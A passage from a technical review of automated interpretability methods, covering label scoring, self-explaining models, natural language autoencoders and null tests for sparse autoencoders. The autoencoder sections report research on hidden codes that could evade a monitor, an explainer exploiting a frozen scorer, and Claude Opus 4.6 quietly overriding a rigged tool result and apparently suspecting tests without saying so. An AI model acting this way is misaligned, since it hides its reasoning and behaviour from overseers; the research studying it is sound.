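As with the best of PRISM's five labels, the highest of 25 scores is partly due to luck. If 25 labels all have a true score of 0.50, and chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest will average about 0.70. Scoring the winners on new passages exposes this luck. When Choi and colleagues did this for 100 neurons, the scores differed by only 0.04 on average. But the same simulator graded both sets of passages, so the check couldn't detect a label that worked for the simulator but not for a human reader.

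On the new passages, the automated labels averaged 0.61 and a human expert's labels averaged 0.55. The expert could see the simulator's scores while revising, but tried only about three labels per neuron. Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, which they had not fine-tuned, as the simulator. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated labels and 0.34 for the expert's, so the automated labels' lead doesn't depend entirely on a simulator trained on similar labels.

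The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 is harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues expected lower scores, since fine-tuning makes a model better at simulation. They also suggest training the simulator on the predictions people make from a label, warning that it may learn patterns people can't interpret and so favour labels that are less useful to them. The low-purity labels Puri and colleagues found came from an explainer trained on labels selected in this way.

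### Training a model to explain itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first posted in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues train an explainer that writes labels without seeing example passages. The explainer receives the feature's direction as a vector, where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a label for it. It learns to do this from thousands of directions that already have labels.

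Li and colleagues also trained explainers on two other tasks, with answers from a different source.

| What the explainer has to predict | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|
| What text activates a feature | Automated labels from Neuronpedia |
| How the output changes when an activation is replaced by one from another input | The subject model's output after the replacement |
| How the output changes when part of the prompt is deleted | The subject model's output after the deletion |

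Only the feature labels came from automated labelling, so an explainer trained on them can inherit their systematic errors. If Neuronpedia's labels often describe a grammatical pattern as a topic, the explainer will learn to do the same for new features, and a comparison with more Neuronpedia labels will score that mistake as correct. For the other two tasks, researchers can check the explainer's answers by running the subject model. For example, they can replace an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the output changes.

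On 1,550 latents that the explainer hadn't seen, its labels had an average simulation score of about 0.45, compared with 0.43 for Neuronpedia's own labels. The explainer may have outscored the labels it was trained on because random errors in thousands of labels tend to cancel out during training. But Li and colleagues also trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels, following the method of Choi and colleagues, so the explainer's labels may score higher simply because the simulator works best with typical wording. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

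The paper's main claim is that a model can learn to explain its own internals better than another model can. When the explainers had to describe whole activations from Llama 3.1 8B instead of single latents, a fine-tuned copy of that model scored 0.50 on simulation, Qwen3 8B scored 0.21 and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.34. The closely related Llama 3 8B did about as well as the copy, at 0.49. Some of the gap arises because a learned map must convert one model's activations before another model can use them. Preparing that map better raised the 70B model's score from 0.13 to 0.34. Li and colleagues found signs of the same advantage on both tasks with measured answers, so the claim depends less on the quality of automated labels.

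### An autoencoder with English in the middle

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need a label for each activation during its main stage of training. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. The text an autoencoder produces describes a whole activation vector $h$ from one layer at one token, whereas a feature label describes one feature across many passages. The method uses two language models, both adapted from the subject model.

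The activation verbalizer is a full copy of the subject model. It reads a fixed prompt containing a placeholder token, whose embedding the pipeline replaces with a rescaled $h$. The verbalizer then writes an explanation $z$ of four or five short passages, in under 500 tokens.

The activation reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ without seeing $h$ or the original text, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate of $h$. Training tries to make that estimate as close to $h$ as possible:

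$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\,\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $AV$ is the verbalizer, $AR$ is the reconstructor, and the loss is the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over activations and the verbalizer's explanations of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale all activations to length 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer's output is a series of word choices, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with $-\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2$ as the reward. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those that lead to the best reconstructions more likely.

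The verbalizer is the explainer and the reconstructor is the scorer. As in simulation, the target is a recorded activation that neither model can alter. But both models change during training, so they can adapt to each other. Training only one of them creates a different problem. The forum post *Exploring generalization in NLAs* describes training a small version and reports that when the reconstructor was frozen, the verbalizer learned to exploit the reconstructor. This is one person's informal report, but the result is what one would expect from training against a fixed scorer.

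To measure quality, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the loss with $V$, the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = \frac{V - \mathcal{L}}{V}, \qquad V = \mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar h\|_2^2$$

If $V$ is 0.50 and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is (0.50 − 0.15)/0.50 = 0.70. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8, with Opus the lowest.

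### Keeping the text readable

The loss does not require $z$ to be English, or to have any meaning a person could recognise. The English comes from how training begins. If both models start as plain copies, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a mid-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start using summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

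Claude saw the text but not the activations, so the verbalizer first learned to describe the model's internal state from another language model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt leads Claude towards a particular kind of answer and adds unknown biases.

A penalty then keeps the verbalizer near this starting point during reinforcement learning, while still letting it improve the reconstruction. As Šekrst and Geld explain, the penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. At each step of the text, it compares the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token with those from after the warm start, and a larger difference lowers the reward more. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

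Readable text could still hide a code in its exact wording. To test for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached the same conclusion on another released autoencoder. Rewording an explanation changed the reconstruction error only 2.1% as much as substituting an explanation of a different activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead compares the reconstructor that trained with the verbalizer to an independent one, which would not have learned the pair's private conventions.

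These tests make a private code unlikely in the autoencoders examined so far. They don't show whether the explanations are true, because translating a false explanation into French doesn't make it true.

### False explanations that reconstruct well

Many of the explanations make false claims about the input text, which readers can check against the text itself. For a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 referred to a specific source that the passage didn't mention. According to the forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, about 64% of that autoencoder's claims about themes held up, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. A language model judged the claims, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it sometimes made mistakes.

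The post describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 that tested how much the reconstruction depends on the explanations being true. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B. One had the usual warm start, and for the other they instructed Claude to make every statement about the text false. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded each claim in the resulting explanations on whether it was true of the text, giving partial credit.

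| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders had almost the same reconstruction quality, although one produced about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning raised the normal autoencoder's score but made its claims less accurate. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had a lower fraction of variance explained (FVE), 0.61, but its claims were true far more often, so FVE is also a poor guide to truth when comparing models.

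The false explanations may have worked because they weren't random. Even when told to make everything false, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the final paragraph of an explanation, which covers that word, matters most for reconstruction. Another autoencoder, trained on the final paragraphs alone, reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied predictably with the text. If Claude tends to invent one kind of detail about recipes and another about sport, a reconstructor can learn to identify the topic from the invented details.

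Some of the text in the explanations seems to contribute little to FVE. In *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming*, another post, a small length penalty made the explanations for Qwen3 8B 28% shorter with almost no change in FVE (up 0.007). A larger penalty made them about 40% shorter and lowered FVE by only 0.015.

Reinforcement learning removes text that is useless for reconstruction if other text would use the space better. In one of the Qwen 2.5 experiments, Claude's summaries all ended with Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. The verbalizer dropped the sentence in fewer than 100 training steps, probably because it had only 150 tokens and the sentence was the same for every activation. A false claim that varies with the text can survive because it helps the reconstructor distinguish activations.

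It's less clear how truthfulness usually changes in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that it rose with reconstruction quality in three open models. Even so, the explanations in those models became more useful to an independent reader model, which made better predictions from an activation's own explanation than from a mismatched one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw gains on five tests of whether the explanations contained known information, though some were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. Explanations can become more useful because their themes get more accurate, even while their details get worse.

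### Identifying an activation and explaining it

A reader can check an explanation for false details about the text. Its claims about what the model is doing with the activation, such as planning a rhyme or deciding to mislead a grader, are harder to check, and Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction doesn't test them.

In their example, an explanation describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words identifies the activation, and may be enough to reconstruct it. The part about softening bad news describes what the state does. If that part adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it would not lower the score. Replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only by as much as the new words moved the reconstructed vector, and the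 score would be just as good if they moved it somewhere nearby.

The argument holds even if characterising words affect the reconstruction, because the score rewards them for where they move the vector, not for being true. Changing the state and watching the output would distinguish the three versions, because they predict different behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested a version of this by deleting single claims and measuring the reconstruction error. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, which suggests some pressure towards truth. But deleting false claims that were related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim relates to the text, and that true claims help most because they tend to be the closest. The trends were noisy. All the claims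 were about the input text, so the test doesn't bear directly on claims about what the model is doing.

Denamganaï's results fit the argument. He used the reconstructor to decide which of two explanations belonged to an activation. It chose the right explanation over one written for a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the wrong explanation differed from the right one by a single false claim, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the time, in a sample of 35. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. Denamganaï also treated the verbalizer's own explanation as correct, although such explanations often contain false details, so some comparisons may have been between two false texts.

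The strength of the objection depends on what the activation contains. If a model is planning to end a line with "rabbit", its activation at the start of that line may carry information about the word. If it does, an explanation that mentions the plan will reconstruct the activation better than one that doesn't, so the reward favours a true claim about processing. But for a claim such as "deciding to soften bad news", the activation might contain only the hedging vocabulary, and then the reward gives no advantage to a true claim about the decision. The score doesn't show which case applies.

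### Evidence from edited explanations and attribution graphs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on the reconstruction score alone. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it", and usually rhymed it with "rabbit". At the line break, before any of the second line existed, the explanation already referred to a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference to alter the activation:

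$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough change at that one token, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

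This is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model, and that the state at the line break influences the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was right, because the vector might push the model towards mice wherever it is added. A useful control would add it at a token whose explanation doesn't mention rabbits. If the rhyme changed just as often, the experiment would be little evidence about the state the verbalizer described.

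A second experiment deals with part of this problem. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number. The researchers edited the explanation at one token so that even numbers led to a penalty instead of a reward. Adding the resulting vector produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did. The edit contained no odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting the words in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. They also report that the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the setup and didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

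Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits changed the output, but offer a weaker reading. Because the vector carries the edit's content, adding the vector could work much like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The result would then show that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs. They add that the evidence came from steering the model, and that any wrong word that identified the same region would have had an equally high reconstruction score.

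Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output, can be used to check explanations without the reconstructor. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem with the answer 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model answered 491 without mentioning the difference. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The graph supported this account, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

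In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, and the explanations referred to the user's supposed native language well before the reply. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

The case studies show that some claims about processing are right and that reading the explanations can lead researchers to real causes. They don't show how often such claims are right, because the researchers chose which cases to follow up and present. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the explanations as a source of hypotheses, reading them for themes, and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several tokens. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less cautious and is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts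 into text".

That advice is hardest to follow where the tool would be most useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. The rate rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It fell or stayed level when they made the prompts more realistic.

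But nobody can observe what the model believes. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way to all of these changes. They propose putting claims that identify an activation in a separate field from claims about its purpose, and marking claims about purpose as unverified until an intervention supports them. The reconstructor makes this easier. A researcher can edit the claim about purpose and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim, and if it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and observe the effect. This test can only distinguish descriptions that predict different behaviour, and "the model believes it is being tested" and "the prompt looks like a benchmark" may predict much the same behaviour.

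## Whether high scores show that the decomposition is right

A high average label score doesn't by itself show that an autoencoder has divided the network into its real parts, because a label can accurately describe a latent that the network doesn't use. One check is a null test, in which researchers run the same pipeline on a decomposition that should be meaningless and see whether its labels score any worse.

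### What a null test can rule out

A high score is evidence for a decomposition only if a wrong decomposition would rarely get one. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{high score})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{high score})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a right decomposition gets a high score 80% of the time and a meaningless one gets one 75% of the time. The ratio of these rates is about 1.07, so a high score should raise an undecided researcher's confidence that the decomposition is right from 50% to about 52%. If meaningless decompositions got high scores only 10% of the time, the researcher's confidence should rise to about 89%. Shuffling labels can't measure how often meaningless decompositions get high scores, because it changes the labels but keeps the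 features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a null test in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis, which did not correct for multiple comparisons, found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the task. At a 5% significance threshold, testing 1,000 spots that don't respond to the task will flag about 50 of them by chance.

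Méloux and colleagues list similar results for most families of interpretability methods and add a small one of their own. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing about sentiment. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted the sentiment better than chance.

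### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the null test on automated labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised 2026). They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of five versions each of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Does a token always enter as the same vector? |
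|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Yes |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random numbers replace all the weights except the vectors that represent tokens | Yes |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random numbers replace all the weights | Yes |
| Untrained | The model has its original weights from before training | Yes |
| Noise control | The weights are the trained ones, but a fresh random vector replaces each token | No |

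In the re-randomised versions, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen latents and scored its own labels by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and all three random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. Detection gave similar results.

The scorer did badly on the noise control, which shows that the method can give low scores. Any clues in the position or number of the fuzzing marks would have been in the noise control's passages too, so the high scores for random networks probably depend on the text and the labels.

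The label scores were also insensitive to some large differences in autoencoder quality. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 32 times fewer latents than usual and only four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse, but its labels scored about the same. Training on only one million tokens did lower the scores, slightly in the earliest layers and sharply in later ones.

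Heap and colleagues recall an earlier result that went the other way. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that label scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. In the Pythia experiments, the random versions also scored relatively low in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. So the score may distinguish trained from random networks at the small sizes where researchers first tried it, but not at the larger sizes they care about. However, the models in the study all come from one family, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters, so the trend covers a limited range.

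### What random networks inherit from text

It seems odd that a network with random weights would have features anyone could label. One possible explanation is that the features are real but come from the text.

The argument is easiest to see with one layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix. Let $z$ be a long list that records which concepts or words are present, mostly zeros, and let the columns of $D$ be their directions. The input to the layer is then

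$$x = Dz + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. If the layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, the output is

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The random layer changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the list $z$ the same. If the word "small" had its own direction before the layer, it still has one afterwards, and an autoencoder can find it. In the noise control, "small" enters as a different vector each time, so it has no stable direction to find.

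Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments on artificial data and word vectors, Heap and colleagues found signs that a random network with such steps preserves the sparse structure of its input and may add more. They leave open which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

If the reply is right, the latents of a random network should be tied to particular tokens, because the network has no learned way to combine words into ideas. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$ in the passages used for labelling, the entropy is

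$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random versions, it was usually lower and didn't show this rise. In these versions, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its label scored. Only the trained model had many latents that responded to varied tokens and still had labels that scored well.

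The label scores did not show this difference because easy and hard successes count equally. A latent for a single word is about as easy to label as a feature can be, so an autoencoder full of such latents can have an excellent average score.

Some of the labels for random networks also contained a familiar error, in which the explainer treated a shared spelling as a shared meaning. One latent responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", in "Tony Stark" and in the name of the lighting company Stark Raving Solutions. Llama described it as nouns for individuals or entities "possessing or having authority over something". Another latent was active on "trainers", which meant tennis coaches in one passage and Asics shoes in another. Its label covered people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations.

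The null test is strong evidence that a high average score doesn't show that a network has learned the features. It is much weaker evidence that the labels are false, since a latent can respond to "small" even in a random network. Heap and colleagues accept that an autoencoder may be faithfully describing the simple things a random network does, and they don't claim that autoencoders miss what trained networks learn.

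A trained network should do better on the null test when the concepts are less obvious in the text. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the positions of several pieces, and no single move in the game record marks it.

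### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Researchers can also impair the autoencoder and leave the network intact. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested three such baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they instead fixed the encoder's directions, which determine when each latent is active. In the "soft-frozen" baseline, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

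Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders and baselines for comparison on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 latents per autoencoder, using up to 15 passages that strongly activated each latent. A separate copy of the model then used each label to classify 50 passages where the latent was active and 50 where it was inactive. The fully trained autoencoder had an average score of 0.90. The closest baselines scored 0.87 according to the paper's summary and 0.88 according to its text. They conclude that a high label score doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

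The conclusion is reasonable, but the closeness of 0.87 to 0.90 is less damning than it looks. Label scores measure whether a label predicts when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen baseline has a fully trained encoder, so its latents could learn when to be active. The frozen-encoder baseline randomises the activation patterns that the labels describe, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The score therefore does separate trained activation patterns from random ones, although it is surprising that so many random patterns can be labelled at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues found something similar when people interpreted random directions in BERT.

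The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction $d$ that moves to the edge of the permitted zone is

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $t$ is any direction at right angles to it. Its cosine similarity with $t$, which training can choose, is 0.6. In the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within the permitted zone of any latent is below $10^{-315}$, which rules out a close match but leaves room for a partial one.

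They tried tighter limits of 0.9 and 0.95. At 0.95 the share of variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69, the causal-editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the probing score barely changed. They didn't measure the label scores again under the tighter limits. The label scores also come from a single run, and the differences between runs in van der Ben and colleagues' tests were often larger than 0.03.

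The results on the other measures are for one autoencoder design in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well the single best latent can sort texts by topic, sentiment or a similar category, with 0.5 as chance. Causal editing tests whether researchers can change one fact without changing others by swapping latent values. For example, they might try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says people speak in Paris.

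| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary compares the trained autoencoder with baseline scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on causal editing, but those scores come from different baselines. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on both. Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing.

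Causal editing is also a weak test in some layers, where even trained autoencoders score so close to an edit that does nothing that a baseline can't score much lower. The score averages how well an edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen autoencoder collapsed during training. It explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

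Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A fair reading of the label scores is that a trained encoder with mostly random directions can get nearly the maximum score. Researchers can therefore learn little from the labels about whether the directions are right.

### Known features that autoencoders missed

The true features of real networks are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity, so a perfect solution was possible.

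In the more realistic version, some features were active thousands of times more often than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of which were among the most frequently active. TopK recovered 43%.

Good reconstruction and poor recovery can go together because a few features do most of the work. If $q$ is the share of features counted from the most frequent down, the spread of frequencies in the experiment means that they account for about

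$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of all activity. The top 8% of features account for roughly 55% of it, and the top 43% for about 99%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct much of the data well while missing thousands of features, and a percentage of features recovered makes TopK look worse than a percentage of activity would.

When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200 at an explained variance of about 0.67. This is a large failure in the easiest setting, but only some designs fail this way. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on each input, and Korznikov and colleagues suspect that this strict limit leaves training less room to find a different solution. TopK also did best on a separate artificial dataset with correlated features.

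It isn't clear how much of this carries over to language models. On real activations, frozen versions of TopK came about as close to the fully trained version as frozen versions of the other designs did to theirs, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't transfer. Their frozen-baseline test can't establish that, since it doesn't measure which true features an autoencoder found. The artificial experiments show that an autoencoder can score well on reconstruction and have the wrong features, but they didn't include labels, so any conclusion about labels is an inference.

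### Another seed, another set of features

If there were one right way to divide a network's activations, autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights should find it repeatedly. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

The latents of two autoencoders come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

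Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no match in the other eight.

Paulo and Belrose found that a significant share of the latents that appeared in only one run had labels that scored well. They labelled every latent in two of the Pythia autoencoders and scored the labels by detection, with an average score of 0.72. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, so the score does contain some information about stability. But one latent found in only one run, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87. The most similar latent in the other autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this example to show a good label with no match, so it isn't evidence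 of how common such cases are.

Overlap depends heavily on the autoencoder. It fell as the number of latents rose and as more of them were active at once, and it rose with longer training. Older ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies had found that small ReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports training an autoencoder with 15 latents five times and matching 93.3% of them. The paper takes this as a sign that small autoencoders avoid the problem. But large autoencoders are the ones that need automated labels, since a person can label 15 latents by hand.

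Barez and colleagues conclude that often fewer than half of the features persist across seeds, that frequent and semantically clear features tend to be stable, and that broader groups of related features may be more consistent. They recommend that researchers report stability alongside reconstruction. *Position* (2025) argues for treating consistency between runs as an essential criterion. It reports that TopK autoencoders can reach a consistency of about 0.97 on artificial data under ideal conditions, where the autoencoder's capacity matches the data.

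Label scores can't replace a check of the decomposition itself. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared them with reference autoencoders trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. The label scores showed no such trend, and in several settings the autoencoders trained on less data scored higher.

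The researchers also tried replacing random sampling with a method that favours unusual activations. Label scores were higher in 79% of matched comparisons, but the reconstruction moved further from the reference. Choosing between the two autoencoders by label score would have meant picking the one that was worse at rebuilding the network's activations.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder trained on a sample of the data will eventually find the same features as one trained on all of it. One condition is that the training objective has a single best set of features, ignoring their order. Statisticians call this identifiability, and Méloux and colleagues think its absence explains most of the fragile results in interpretability. If several sets fit equally well, more data won't narrow them down to one.

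Features that vary between seeds are not necessarily noise. Ghosh and colleagues summarise *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) as finding that such features contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. Two runs can recover the same plane in activation space with different axes. The plane is then a property of the network, but the labels are attached to the axes, which depend on the run.

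### Blue squares and Einstein

Changing the number of latents also changes what they represent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. Their example uses images of three shapes in three colours. A small autoencoder can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. Both describe every image exactly, but the sparsity penalty favours the larger autoencoder.

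Label scores can't show which autoencoder has the right decomposition. "Blue" is a perfect label for a latent in the small autoencoder and "blue square" for one in the large autoencoder, and a careful scorer would give both a balanced accuracy of 1.0. If the network computes colour and shape separately, the small autoencoder's six latents are closer to what it does, but the passages used for scoring don't show how the network computes them.

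Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders for GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 latents by moving latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed something. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had a latent for "make sure", and the closest latents in the 768 version had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Other latents made the reconstruction worse until the researchers removed the smaller autoencoder's version of the same information. Some of these resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's latents at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

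They then trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, to break each latent into parts. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. The parts resembled the latents of an ordinary small autoencoder, but they explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the breakdown is partial. Some of it may also be accidental or reflect how words occur together in text, since the latent for the Android operating system included a part about Californian cities.

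To check that the pieces made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the descriptions of a latent's pieces and asked it to pick the right latent from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, GPT-4o mini had also written all the descriptions, and it had described each piece by reading about the latents that contain it, which would include the right answer. Each piece belongs to about 85 latents on average, so the descriptions probably gave away little about the right answer.

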